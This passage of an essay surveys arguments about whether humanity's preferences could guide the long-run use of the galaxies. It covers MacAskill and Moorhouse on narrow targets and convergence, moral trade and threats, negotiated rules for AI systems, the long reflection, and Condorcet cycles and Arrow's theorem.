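Besides using all the galaxies, people would have to use them in almost exactly the right way. The authors expect the best uses to be far better than typical ones, as the best human experiences seem to be. They quote Bertrand Russell's remark that he would often have given the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, though they suspect he was exaggerating. They also cite a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most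 intense. This is weak evidence about the best use of a galaxy, because intensity is not the same as value and the respondents were comparing memories.

Someone who holds this view must also accept alarming gambles, such as preferring a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed common-sense utopia confined to our solar system. Many people would avoid this by putting an upper limit on how much value there can be. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that, even with most such limits, only a narrow range of futures would be near-best.

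If the limit applies to the whole universe, humanity's contribution is probably a tiny part of the total, since the universe may contain vast numbers of alien civilisations. A small enough piece of any smooth curve is almost straight, so value would still grow almost in proportion to the resources humanity used, and the target would be about as narrow as before.

The limit could instead apply only to what humanity adds. A single common-sense utopia around one star might then reach at least half the limit, which makes a good future seem easy to achieve. But if good and bad things have separate limits of equal size, one star system's worth of bad things would reach at least half the limit on badness. A civilisation spread over all 10²² stars within reach would then lose half the possible value if just one part in 10²² of it was bad.

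More futures count as mostly great if people subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit on how good a future can be. A large, happy civilisation could contain a good deal of suffering and still be mostly great. MacAskill and Moorhouse object that this makes tiny changes matter too much. If there were just enough happy galaxies to cancel out a million galaxies of suffering, adding one common-sense utopia around one star would turn a future with a total value of zero into a mostly-great one, which seems absurd. If nothing limits how bad a future can be, people who hold this view may also have to favour extinction, because a small chance of a terrible future could outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one.

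These objections have some force, but they only show that wide-target views have strange implications. The view that makes the target narrowest has strange implications too, including the 0.001% gamble.

### Why present agreement is weak evidence

People sometimes hit narrow targets by aiming at them. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay by the same authors, therefore asks whether most people with power would come to hold the correct moral view and want to act on it.

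The motive meant here is wanting to do whatever is best, even if it turns out to be something unexpected. A woman who helps the poor because she cares about them, and who would carry on unchanged if she learned that something else was better, does not have this motive.

People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, partly because these things are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of them, people would face questions like whether to build happiness machines, and they could disagree about those.

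People also have strong reasons to conform. Those with unusual moral views risk disapproval and find it harder to trade or cooperate with others. Outward conformity can also become sincere. Polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church in the nineteenth century, and the US government pressed the Church to end it. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

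Finally, people have done little moral reflection so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to walkers who set out from the same spot. After ten metres the walkers must still be close together, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart. If they wander at random, the expected distance between any two grows with the square root of time, so walking a hundred times as long leaves them about ten times as far apart.

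The comparison is a good reason not to infer future agreement from present agreement, but it depends on the walkers wandering with no common destination. If good arguments lead people toward the same views, even people who start far apart could end up largely agreeing.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that improved attitudes to slavery, democracy and the status of women in much of the world may not show such a pull, because people naturally approve of the values that shaped them. If Germany had won the Second World War, prevailing values might be more authoritarian, and people might regard that as progress. Victims of past wrongs also campaigned against them, whereas chickens can't campaign and people could design digital minds that never complain.

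Values may not be converging at all. The authors cite *Worldwide divergence of values*, in which Jackson and Medvedev found that Western countries and others grew further apart over 40 years on matters such as divorce and euthanasia. The authors say they have not vetted the paper.

### The dilemma about moral truth

MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument against convergence is a dilemma. Suppose first that moral realism is true, meaning that some moral facts hold whatever anyone thinks. People would then have something to converge on, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this makes agreement more likely. But they expect the true morality to demand things that most people do not want to do.

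Philosophers disagree about whether believing that something is wrong automatically gives a person some motive to avoid it. If it does, people might prefer not to learn what morality demands, much as they avoid lectures about giving to charity. If it doesn't, they might learn it and ignore it. Many people already believe they should give more to charity but don't.

This part of the argument gives grounds for doubt, but not for confident pessimism. People sometimes make large sacrifices for moral beliefs, and the claim that the true morality would be alien to most people is a guess about a theory nobody has yet identified.

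If there are no such facts, the correct view for each person might be whatever she would want after ideal reflection. That view should appeal to her more than an alien moral truth would, but there is less reason to expect other people to end up wanting the same thing.

Suppose two people reflect for a long time and both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible. They would still have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including experiences nobody has ever had. If their answers differed slightly, each might think the other was wasting most of the galaxies she controlled.

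People who are not utilitarians would have even more to settle. They would need to decide how to weigh beauty and knowledge against happiness, and whether more of a good thing eventually stops adding value. They would also need to decide how to reflect, including how far to trust their intuitions and how much they are willing to change. MacAskill and Moorhouse call these choices "free parameters". They say that relying on shared human preferences to settle them is like expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

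Some readers told the authors that, after reflection, they would want other people to get what those people want. The authors reply that everyone involved would have changed enormously by then, and they compare the readers to a six-year-old who is confident that she and a classmate will be best friends forever. This is a good answer to someone who expects other people to end up similar to her, but a weaker one to someone who wants others to get what they want whether or not they are similar. She could value a galaxy that someone else had arranged in a way she would not have chosen.

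The free parameters also matter much less if many different futures are nearly as good as the best one. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of happiness would have little to regret if each thought that galaxies shaped by the other's idea were nearly as good as galaxies shaped by her own.

For the same reason, Forethought doubts the popular middle position that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs. If agreement has to be very precise, a common human starting point is not enough to produce it. Something about the world, such as much stronger arguments for one view than for any other, would have to lead people to the same values, and it might lead aliens and AIs to them too.

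### Whether great wealth would make people altruistic

Another hope is that people would become generous once they were rich enough. Most people care at least slightly about others, and spending more on oneself soon brings little benefit. MacAskill and Moorhouse express this as U = f(x) + y, where U is how well a person's wishes are satisfied, x is what she spends on herself, y is what she spends on others, and f rises more and more slowly as x grows.

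Suppose someone values spending x dollars on herself at a million times the natural logarithm of x, and values each dollar spent on others at 1. An extra dollar spent on herself is then worth 1,000,000 ÷ x, so she spends her first million dollars on herself and gives away the rest. With $2 million she gives away half, and with $1 billion she gives away 99.9%, although she cares about others no more than before. The authors think advanced technology could make decision-makers millions or even billions of times richer than people are today, so most resources could go toward doing good even if decision-makers have only a faint wish to do good.

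Today's billionaires do not behave like this. The authors estimate their total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that income. The giving figure is rough and rests partly on an estimate that people with over $30 million gave $190 billion in 2022. The authors attribute about a quarter of that to billionaires because they hold about a quarter of the group's wealth.

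The 6% figure may understate billionaires' generosity, because they save most of their income. The authors guess that donations make up 20–50% of what billionaires spend, and some of their savings may go to charity later. Even so, the simple formula predicts that a person with $10 billion, which is far more than she could easily spend on herself, would give nearly all of it away.

The formula also assumes that only altruistic wishes are hard to satisfy, but other wishes can be too. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or want thousands of happy copies of herself. She might collect galaxies, or want a bigger galactic art installation than her rival's. Other people would spend without limit on an ideology. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that people will probably spend a larger share of their resources altruistically as they get richer, but they see no strong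 reason to expect most spending to be altruistic, or the altruists to agree with one another.

Altruists might also gain influence by saving while other people spend. But selfish people and ideologues can be patient too, and the most important decisions may come before the savings have had time to grow.

### Small differences and extreme power

In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith arrives at a similar worry from Yudkowsky's own premises. Yudkowsky claims that human value is fragile, so that an AI with almost the right values could produce a worthless future. If the AI's values left out boredom, for example, it might repeat a single perfect experience forever.

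One argument that popular wishes would miss most of the future's value is an extreme form of Goodhart's law. Pursuing one goal may also advance another in ordinary conditions, but stop doing so when someone pursues the first as hard as possible. Carlsmith asks why this argument should apply only to machines. Some of his friends, for example, would be happy with endlessly repeated perfect experiences, or with good experiences in a simulated world. Yudkowsky seems to think either future would contain nothing of value.

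Carlsmith's other example compares classical utilitarians with negative utilitarians, who care above all about preventing suffering. The two groups think in similar ways and read the same blogs. But if each could do what it liked with the galaxies, the classical utilitarians would fill them with bliss and the negative utilitarians would leave them empty.

People's values might grow more alike as they reflected. Carlsmith calls this "a strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He does not claim that it is false, and he distrusts where the opposite assumption leads. Someone who thought that any small difference in values would ruin the future could not trust even herself tomorrow, since reading a book tonight might change her values slightly.

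Carlsmith thinks that many people, given complete power, would do much better than an AI that turned everything into paperclips. He also quotes a reply by Katja Grace, who points out that a face without a nose does not look like a face, but that AI systems trained to draw faces rarely leave out the nose. A small error could ruin everything in theory but be one that nobody makes in practice. The differences between people's values may be harmless, but nobody has shown that they are.

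### Values that may survive reflection

People may not want to reflect, or may refuse to act on their conclusions. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook, and ask them how to act on it. People with superintelligent advisers might do the same. An environmentalist could ask her adviser how best to protect nature and never ask whether nature matters as much as she thinks.

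She might also reject advice she believed was right. In the paper's example, someone is choosing a birthday present for her partner. She suspects that after countless years of moral reflection she would see no reason to favour her partner over a stranger, but she may well buy the present anyway.

Fanatics are more dangerous. In a fanatical creed, doubt is usually a sin or a betrayal, so its followers have reason to avoid anything that might change their minds. A fanatic with enough power might try to change any facts that contradicted the creed.

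Yudkowsky's proposal avoids part of this problem because the AI does the reflecting. A man who refused to look at the evidence could not stop the AI from adding it to its model of him. His false beliefs about his enemies would disappear from the model, and much of his hatred might too. But the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer forever is not obviously a factual mistake. Thomas Aquinas reasoned carefully and still taught that the blessed in heaven see the sufferings of the damned so that they may enjoy their own happiness more.

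People can be malevolent without holding a creed. Some people who enjoy cruelty wish they didn't, and reflection might free them from it, as it would free Fred from his hatred of Steve. Others are proud of their cruelty and think pity is weakness. More facts and clearer reasoning would not obviously change them, and might only make them better at being cruel.

People who would fill a galaxy with suffering matter even if they are rare. A selfish person who wastes a galaxy leaves it worth little, but these people would make it worse than empty. With even a small share of the resources, they could cancel out much of the good that everyone else did.

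### Reasons to expect more agreement

Yudkowsky expected some agreement because many disputes rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that advanced AI could settle many such disputes. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Correcting such mistakes would not obviously settle what to do with the galaxies, because the person who wants a nature preserve and the person who wants inhabited planets might agree on every fact about the galaxies.

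The philosopher Michael Smith, whose work the paper cites, defends the stronger claim that fully rational people would all want the same things done in the same circumstances. His argument starts from how people talk about reasons. If Anna says there is a good reason to keep a certain promise and Ben says there isn't, they seem to contradict each other. But if reasons depended on each person's own starting desires, both could be right without disagreeing. Smith concludes that people who argue about reasons assume that rational people would end up agreeing.

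Smith thinks people would converge on the same desires by making their own more coherent. They would look for general desires that made sense of their particular ones and drop any that did not fit. David Sobel, another philosopher, denies that this would lead everyone to the same desires. Anna and Ben could each end up with well-informed and coherent desires that differed because they had started with different ones. Sobel seems right about coherence, since it is easy to describe two coherent sets of desires that conflict. Smith may be right about what people assume when they argue, but that assumption could be false.

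MacAskill and Moorhouse also largely assume that people would discover the correct values by reflecting, but people might instead discover them by experience. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the possibility that goodness is a feature of certain experiences, and that anyone who has such an experience tends to recognise it as good. People who were only looking for happiness might then all arrive at the same valuable experiences. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this idea has some merit, but they worry that humans may be no more able to have the best experiences than a bat is to know what it is like to be human.

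One objection is that people might reach a great future without aiming for one. Hardly anyone in history tried to make the whole world rich, but it became much richer because people traded to make money for themselves. The reply is that moral value may not work like wealth. People who pursue their own interests have no reason to create happy lives that do not benefit them, and they might create digital servants that are useful to them but miserable.

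In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised this to nearly 10% after encountering some of the arguments in *Convergence and Compromise*, then settled on 5–10% after studying them further. *Convergence and Compromise* places most of its hope in moral trade, in which people with different values make exchanges that improve the world according to each person's values.

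An expected value of 5–10% of the maximum could reflect about one chance in fifteen of a near-perfect future and very little value otherwise, so it does not imply that the future will probably be worth 5–10% of the maximum. The estimate rose about tenfold because of philosophical arguments, without any new measurements, and further arguments could presumably change it greatly again.

### If the target is wide

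Ordinary wishes might be good enough if many different futures are nearly as good as the best one. Someone might care mainly that her family and friends live well and that nothing terrible happens to anyone else. She could get most of what she wanted without converting other people to her values or settling distant galaxies, so by her standards Earthly Utopia might be close to the best possible future.

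The argument from free parameters would then be much weaker. People who agreed on abundance, freedom and the prevention of suffering could disagree about almost everything else and still reach a mostly-great future. The worry about fanatics and sadists would remain, because even a wide range of mostly-great futures would exclude those in which powerful people torment others on a large scale.

Nobody knows whether a wide range of futures would count as mostly great, so MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider how to judge a future when unsure which moral view is right. In one example, a person divides her confidence equally among three moral views. A common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the view that sets no limit on value, and 0.8 on each of the two that do. The average is about 0.53, just enough to count as mostly great.

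That average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. The authors think the most plausible ways of comparing moral views make the gap larger on the view without a limit. Giving that view more weight lowers the average, and a common-sense utopia soon falls below 0.5. They say such comparisons are very difficult and avoid drawing strong conclusions from them. Whether a pleasant future counts as mostly great may therefore depend on how one compares moral theories, and philosophers have no agreed way to do that.

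MacAskill and Moorhouse's method also fits ordinary people badly. It applies only to moral views that can rank every pair of futures consistently and put numbers on the differences. In a footnote, they say that most people today probably have no such ranking, and they leave those people out of the discussion. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or if she has never thought about other galaxies, no future is best by her present standards, so she has no maximum to fall short of. When MacAskill and Moorhouse say that popular wishes would miss most of what the future could be worth, they are measuring the loss by more coherent values than most people have.

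## The case for doing without a single shared plan

A person who wants the galaxies left empty and a person who wants them full of life may never agree on one plan, but they could each take half of them. Neither would have to persuade the other, and nobody would have to work out what they want as a group. Several writers think humanity should approach the long-run future similarly. Some would divide the resources and let people trade. Others would act only on the few things nearly everyone agrees about, have people agree on rules instead of goals, or put off the big choices until people know more.

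### Dividing and trading

MacAskill and Moorhouse place most of their hope in moral trade. In an example from Forethought, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter. Bob starts recycling, Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better for it, although neither has changed their mind.

The same could work for galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that most people are content with a common-sense utopia, while a small group of total utilitarians want as much happiness as possible and so value every extra galaxy. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave everything else to the utilitarians.

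For example, suppose the majority starts with 99% of each of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, and the utilitarians start with 1% of each. The majority cares only about the Milky Way, so it starts with 99% of what it wants. The utilitarians care about all the galaxies equally, so they start with 1% of what they want. The utilitarians then trade their 1% of the Milky Way for the majority's 99% of every other galaxy. The majority now has everything it wants, and the utilitarians have all but one 20-billionth of what they want.

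Both groups do so well because they value different things. People could trade on other differences too. Some might want star systems with habitable planets, while others want to preserve the most beautiful regions. Some want resources soon, and others are happy to wait. If nobody can tell whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy, people who don't mind that risk could take it on from people who do. A minority that cares about digital minds could also offer resources to an indifferent majority in exchange for treating those minds well, as long as doing so took few resources.

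Many ordinary wishes would use almost none of the available resources. Someone who mainly wants her family and friends to live well needs only a tiny part of one galaxy. An environmentalist who wants every galaxy left alone is harder to satisfy, because each settlement is a loss to her, even if she never sees it and her own share stays empty.

Trade also works badly for people whose preferences are incoherent or ill-informed. A shrewd trader could take galaxies from someone with cyclic preferences, much as the dean took money from the candidate. Someone who had never thought about other galaxies might sell her share for a nicer house and regret it once she learned more. The least coherent and least informed people would tend to lose the most, even though every exchange would be voluntary.

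A majority could also prevent the trades. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that it could ban things it doesn't especially value but a minority prizes. The majority in the Milky Way example might outlaw the utilitarians' blissful galaxies as unnatural, even though it had no other use for them. A rule against such bans would protect the utilitarians, but it might also protect people doing something terrible.

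### When both sides want everything

Suppose instead that each group's score grows in proportion to the resources it controls. The majority again starts with 99% of the galaxies and the utilitarians with 1%. Each galaxy now adds one 20-billionth to the score of the group that holds it. No trade of galaxies can raise both scores, so the utilitarians stay at 0.01.

The groups could still gain if one way of using a galaxy served both. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. Suppose each side controls half the galaxies, and a galaxy of wise and blissful beings is worth 90% as much to each side as a galaxy used entirely its own way. If they fill all the galaxies with such beings, each side's score rises from 0.5 to 0.9. But if such a galaxy is worth only 40% as much, both sides do better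 by each using its own half as it prefers.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think large gains of this kind are unlikely if each side's best use of resources is very specific. People with similar values may even make worse trading partners. Two people who value worship but worship different gods can't satisfy both aims with one activity, and either might find it easier to make a deal with an environmentalist.

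If trade adds little, the outcome depends heavily on how much people with good values control at the start. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that altruists would be about ten times as common among people who want unlimited resources as in the general population, because few other people today want anything on a cosmic scale. If one person in a thousand were an altruist of the right kind, they would make up about 1% of the people competing for distant galaxies. If they got 1% of the galaxies and value grows in proportion to resources, they would achieve about 1% of the possible value. The tenfold guess is rough, and it could be too high if great wealth or long reflection leads many other people to want galaxies too.

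### Threats

People who can trade with each other can also extort each other. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he refuses, the animals suffer, and if he pays, she spends the resources on things he considers worthless. Either way, he would probably think the world would have been better without her.

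A few threats could do enormous damage if people carried them out. Suppose 1% of all resources go to carrying out threats, and a galaxy of suffering counts 60 times as much as a galaxy of flourishing. The future is then worth 0.99 − 0.60 = 0.39, which is too low to count as mostly great. Even if nobody carried out a threat, decent people could lose most of their resources, because they would be less willing to make threats themselves.

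A legal system might forbid extortion, but MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that every group would accept such a system or that it would last. They think that if people could reliably prevent threats, trade would lead to a mostly-great future on most of the moral views they consider. The exceptions are views on which value has no upper limit. They admit they have not studied threats closely. Little public research on threats exists, partly because learning about them can make people more likely to use them.

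Cederborg's example of the 1% who want to create a hell shows that the rules of a negotiation can give people power without their making an explicit threat. In the example, the 1% get their power from the lottery that would make one person dictator if the talks failed. If failed talks led to an empty universe instead, the majority would have no hell to fear. The 1% could still hold out for a better deal, but they could no longer demand everything.

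An empty universe is not a neutral fallback either. The environmentalist who wants every galaxy left alone could reject every offer and get what she wants. Any rule for what happens when talks fail gives an advantage to whoever dislikes that outcome least.

### Acting only where people agree

No general method can combine everyone's preferences into one sensible ranking of every possible option. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, propose using the parts of a ranking that people share. A society may prefer A to B and A to C without having any preference between B and C. Korinek and Balwit call an AI "socially aligned" if its choices never contradict the preferences society has.

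For example, nearly everyone might prefer either a nature preserve or inhabited planets to a galaxy full of paperclips, while society has no settled preference between the first two. A socially aligned AI must then avoid making paperclips, but it could choose either the preserve or the planets. People who favor one or the other would want to know how it would choose.

If the AI required everyone to agree, it would have very few instructions to follow, so Korinek and Balwit would also accept near-universal agreement. They give as examples the principles that people should save lives and should not actively discriminate against minorities, even though a few people disagree. This gives the AI more instructions, but a large enough majority could overrule a small group on something that matters enormously to that group.

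Near-universal agreement can also be inconsistent. With 100 options, 99% of people could prefer the first to the second, 99% could prefer the second to the third, and so on, until 99% prefer the hundredth to the first. This happens if each 1% of the population ranks the options in the same circular order but starts at a different option. Real opinions are unlikely to follow this pattern, but the example shows that overwhelming agreement on individual comparisons does not guarantee a coherent plan.

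Some gaps in society's ranking are harmless because people agree to leave the choice to individuals. For example, companies may design products as they like and compete, even though one company's success hurts its rivals. In other cases, people want different things and any choice will cause conflict. Korinek and Balwit leave these cases to governance, meaning the laws and institutions that settle disputes. They also expect large groups to agree on less than small ones, so humanity as a whole would have the fewest shared preferences. An AI might therefore have firm instructions to avoid atrocities but almost none about what to build.

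A benevolent planner could fill the gaps in people's preferences by guessing what they would want, but Korinek and Balwit warn that even a perfect altruist becomes a dictator once she misjudges what society prefers or society changes its mind. In ordinary politics, voters can remove her at an election, but they could not recover the resources of a galaxy she had already used up.

### Agreeing on rules

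In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues reject the idea of a single powerful AI that works out what everyone prefers, adds it up and aims for the highest total. They doubt that anyone can compare all of one person's values on a single scale, let alone compare them between people. They also think that calculating the best plan for everybody would be impossibly complicated, whereas markets divide the work among many people. AI developers have investors to satisfy and national laws to obey, so they have little reason to build something that serves all of humanity equally. Anyone who did build it could end up imposing their own values on everyone else.

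Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose many AI systems, each following rules negotiated by the people it affects. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and a personal assistant would help its owner but refuse to harm anyone else. The rules could give some people a veto. For example, most users might enjoy an AI that wrote copyrighted stories for them, and adding up their enjoyment would favour allowing it, but a negotiated rule could let the copyright holders refuse.

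Gabriel argues that people can follow the same fair principles without sharing the same beliefs. The argument draws on the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought that people with different beliefs could accept the same principles for different reasons. Rawls also suggested looking for fair principles by imagining people choosing from behind a "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their own beliefs or their place in society. Someone who didn't know whether she would want a nature preserve or inhabited planets would have reason to set aside some galaxies for each. How many would depend on how cautious she was and whether she knew how common each view was.

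People may fail to agree on rules too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that this often does little harm. If each group's AI hardly affects anyone outside the group, the groups can run their own systems and lose only the benefits of working together. If the systems could seriously harm other people, everyone has a reason to agree on minimum safety standards.

They also suggest that AI systems could follow rules that people *would* agree to, without waiting for them to negotiate. This is a sensible way to fill a small gap in an existing contract. Applied to the galaxies, it would have the same main difficulty as Yudkowsky's proposal, because an AI would have to predict the outcome of a hypothetical negotiation among billions of people. People also have no experience with anyone who manages a galaxy, whereas they have dealt with enough drivers and assistants to know roughly what makes a good one.

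Negotiated rules might deal better with cruelty, depending on what makes an agreement fair. If a fair agreement must leave everyone better off than they would be at a fair starting point, then it must also benefit a person who enjoys other people's suffering. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon asked instead whether anyone could reasonably reject the rules. Losing the chance to torment people does not seem like a reasonable ground for rejecting them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards tests like Scanlon's, but people would still have to agree on which objections are reasonable, and a religious fanatic is unlikely to accept that his own are unreasonable.

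### Postponing the choice

MacAskill has proposed a "long reflection", as has the philosopher Toby Ord in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, then spend a long time, perhaps centuries, working out what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. People would need to agree to wait, but they could decide later which future to aim for. The idea is attractive if most people have hardly thought about what future they want.

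MacAskill has since developed his idea of viatopia ("by way of this place"), a society whose people have not yet settled on a destination. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he adds that such a society must already be heading towards a future close to the best possible one. He worries that without some positive vision, markets and rivalry between countries will determine what comes after superintelligence, and he sees little reason to expect the result to be nearly as good as it could be.

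The definition allows society to keep changing, but it requires somebody to judge whether society is on track when nobody knows where it should end up. The environmentalist might think a civilisation was on track only if it sent out no spacecraft, while the settler might think the same civilisation was wasting its best opportunity.

Waiting also needs enforcement. Anyone who broke an agreement to wait and launched could claim galaxies that everyone else was still discussing. Preventing early launches for centuries would take either a very durable agreement or a government with power over the whole world.

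The economist Robin Hanson has criticised the long reflection, and he also worries about world government more generally. Companies, legal systems and software all seem to decay as they age, and a world government might get worse at its job because it had no competitors. Assadi calls this the problem of "rot" in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, and also quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who fears that a global totalitarian state could last much longer than earlier totalitarian states. Its rulers would have no freer country to compare themselves with, and they could let the economy and science stagnate without falling behind anybody. People might therefore never get to choose their future, even if they had set up the world government to keep their options open.

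### If nobody chooses

If people neither agree on a plan nor enforce a delay, the result may be what Assadi calls an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen.

His main historical example is agriculture. Early farmers were less well nourished than hunter-gatherers and had more diseases. But farming produced more food from the same land, so farming societies had more people and tended to win fights with hunter-gatherers over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Hardly anyone would have chosen this outcome, and no one was in a position to choose it.

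Space settlement could go the same way. Settlers who used all their resources to reproduce and claim more space would spread faster than settlers who stopped to build a utopia or protect a nature preserve. Eventually most of the universe might belong to beings who wanted little except to reproduce.

Doing without a shared plan need not lead to this. Assadi counts a compromise as a chosen future if the most powerful groups could have bargained their way to it, even if it leaves all of them partly dissatisfied. The divided galaxies would therefore count as chosen, provided that competition did not later undo the division. He identifies three conditions that could hold competition back:

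- a world government
- strong coordination between independent groups
- technology that makes defence much easier than attack

He finds it hard to see how people could avoid an evolutionary future without a world government, strong coordination or a defensive advantage. If he is right, an evolutionary future is at least as likely as the failure of all three conditions. Suppose someone gives a world government a 50% chance of arising, strong coordination a 50% chance if there is no world government, and a defensive advantage a 50% chance if there is neither. The chance that all three fail is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. For that figure to fall below 1%, each of the three estimates would have to be nearly 80%. These probabilities are only illustrations, and they leave out the chance that humanity goes extinct first.

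Groups can sometimes coordinate without a government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each fisher moved one spot along every day, and they watched one another for cheating. These rules were much easier to enforce than a division of the cosmos would be, because a fisher could see whether someone else was in his spot.

A division can also be unstable when everyone fully understands it. In another of Assadi's examples, two countries agree that the stronger one would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving the stronger country 60% of the disputed resources. But those resources might make it stronger still, and it could then demand more. The weaker country therefore has reason to refuse the deal unless something prevents further demands.

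MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that superintelligence will make unbreakable contracts possible. For example, rivals might jointly build robots to enforce their treaties. Assadi is more cautious and describes a 2015 programming contest about nuclear disarmament. Contestants had to write inspection software that looked honest to expert readers but secretly helped a country cheat. The winning program could identify an object containing very little nuclear material as a real weapon. A country could then get credit for dismantling fakes while keeping its real weapons.

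If defence were strong enough, groups would not have to trust each other. Some Andaman Islanders remained hunter-gatherers partly because farming societies could not reach them until ships improved. The expansion of the universe will eventually isolate groups of galaxies in a similar way. But strong defence would make a civilisation that tortured its own digital minds as safe from interference as a peaceful one.

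### Choosing the rules

People can divide the galaxies without agreeing on what the galaxies are for, but they must agree on how to divide them. They have to decide how much each person starts with, and whether animals, digital minds and future people get a share. They also have to decide what counts as a threat, what a majority may ban, who enforces the agreements and what happens if talks fail.

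These rules can affect the future as much as a shared plan would. In the Milky Way example, the utilitarians owned 1% of every galaxy before they traded. If the majority had owned everything, the utilitarians would have had nothing to offer for the distant galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the result of any bargain depends heavily on how much power each side has and when the bargain takes place.

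The rules are therefore also a specification, although a smaller one than a complete plan for the cosmos. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people could agree on norms and principles far more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome. Everyday politics gives this some support, since people who disagree deeply about religion often live under the same property laws. But they can also change laws that turn out to be bad.

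Yudkowsky objected to starting with separate individual wishes because nobody would be able to change the rules that kept people apart. A common body with the power to amend the rules could remedy this, but a body powerful enough to correct a mistake could also take back the utilitarians' galaxies. A high threshold for amendments would make this less likely but would also make real mistakes harder to fix.

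People could reduce the risk by dividing only a few galaxies at first, since those would be enough for most ordinary wishes. The rest could stay unclaimed while everyone found out how well the rules worked, though someone would still have to stop the fastest settlers from taking those galaxies.

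## Whether conflicting and mistaken preferences can be combined into one consistent plan

People who divide the galaxies still have to decide some things together, such as how large each share should be, so they need a rule for aggregating their preferences. Majority voting, the obvious choice, can fail to give a consistent result even when each voter's preferences are consistent.

Suppose a population must choose one use for the distant galaxies. Option A is a nature preserve, B is inhabited planets and C is happiness machines. The population has three groups of equal size:

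- The first group prefers A to B and B to C.
- The second group prefers B to C and C to A.
- The third group prefers C to A and A to B.

The first and third groups prefer the preserve to the planets, so A beats B by two to one. The first and second groups prefer the planets to the machines, so B beats C by the same margin. But the second and third groups prefer the machines to the preserve, so C beats A. Whichever future the planner builds, there is another that two-thirds of the population would prefer.

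The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of majority cycle in 1785. The voters' collective preferences form a cycle, like those of the candidate with three contracts, although no individual voter's preferences do. If the voters decide between one pair at a time and drop the loser, the winner depends on which pair they start with.

### Arrow's theorem

A different rule might avoid cycles. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with more than two options, no rule for combining people's rankings can meet a short list of conditions. In the modern form that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), there are five:

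- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works whatever consistent rankings people have.
- *Social ordering*: the rule always produces a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Pareto condition*: if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective does too.
- *Nondictatorship*: there is no one person whose preferences the collective always shares, whatever everybody else wants.
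- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: how the collective ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Majority voting meets all of these except social ordering. Independence is the hardest to understand, and the Borda count is an example of a rule that breaks it. With three options, each voter gives two points to her first choice and one to her second. Suppose three people rank the preserve first, the planets second and the machines last, while two people rank the planets first, the machines second and the preserve last. The preserve gets 6 points and the planets get 7, so the planets win.

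Now suppose the two people who favour the planets change their minds about the machines and rank them last. The preserve gets 8 points and the planets still get 7, so the preserve wins. Nobody has changed her mind about whether the preserve is better than the planets, but the collective ranking of the two has reversed. The two who favour the planets therefore have a reason to lie, because they do better by ranking the preserve last, whatever they really think of the machines.

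Even so, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues conclude in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that independence is the condition to weaken. If independence is kept, a rule that combines rankings will have a dictator, a small ruling group or people with vetoes. Without it, many rules become available, though they can produce different results from the same votes.

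Relaxing social ordering helps less. One could require only that strict preferences never form a cycle, so that A could tie with B and B with C while A beats C. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that the only rules this adds are oligarchies. In an oligarchy, some group gets its way whenever its members all agree, and each member can block any collective preference that opposes her own. If the group is the whole population, the environmentalist and the settler block each other, and the collective treats the preserve and the planets as tied.

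### Why an arbitrary population makes this harder

Arrow's theorem shows that nobody can choose a rule in advance and be sure it will meet the other conditions whatever people turn out to want. It does not show that any real population has a majority cycle. A planner who knew everyone's rankings would only need a rule that works for those rankings. But whoever designs a control interface for an arbitrary population doesn't know the rankings, which may also change while the plan is under way. Even three people ranking three options can produce 2,197 combinations of rankings if ties are allowed.

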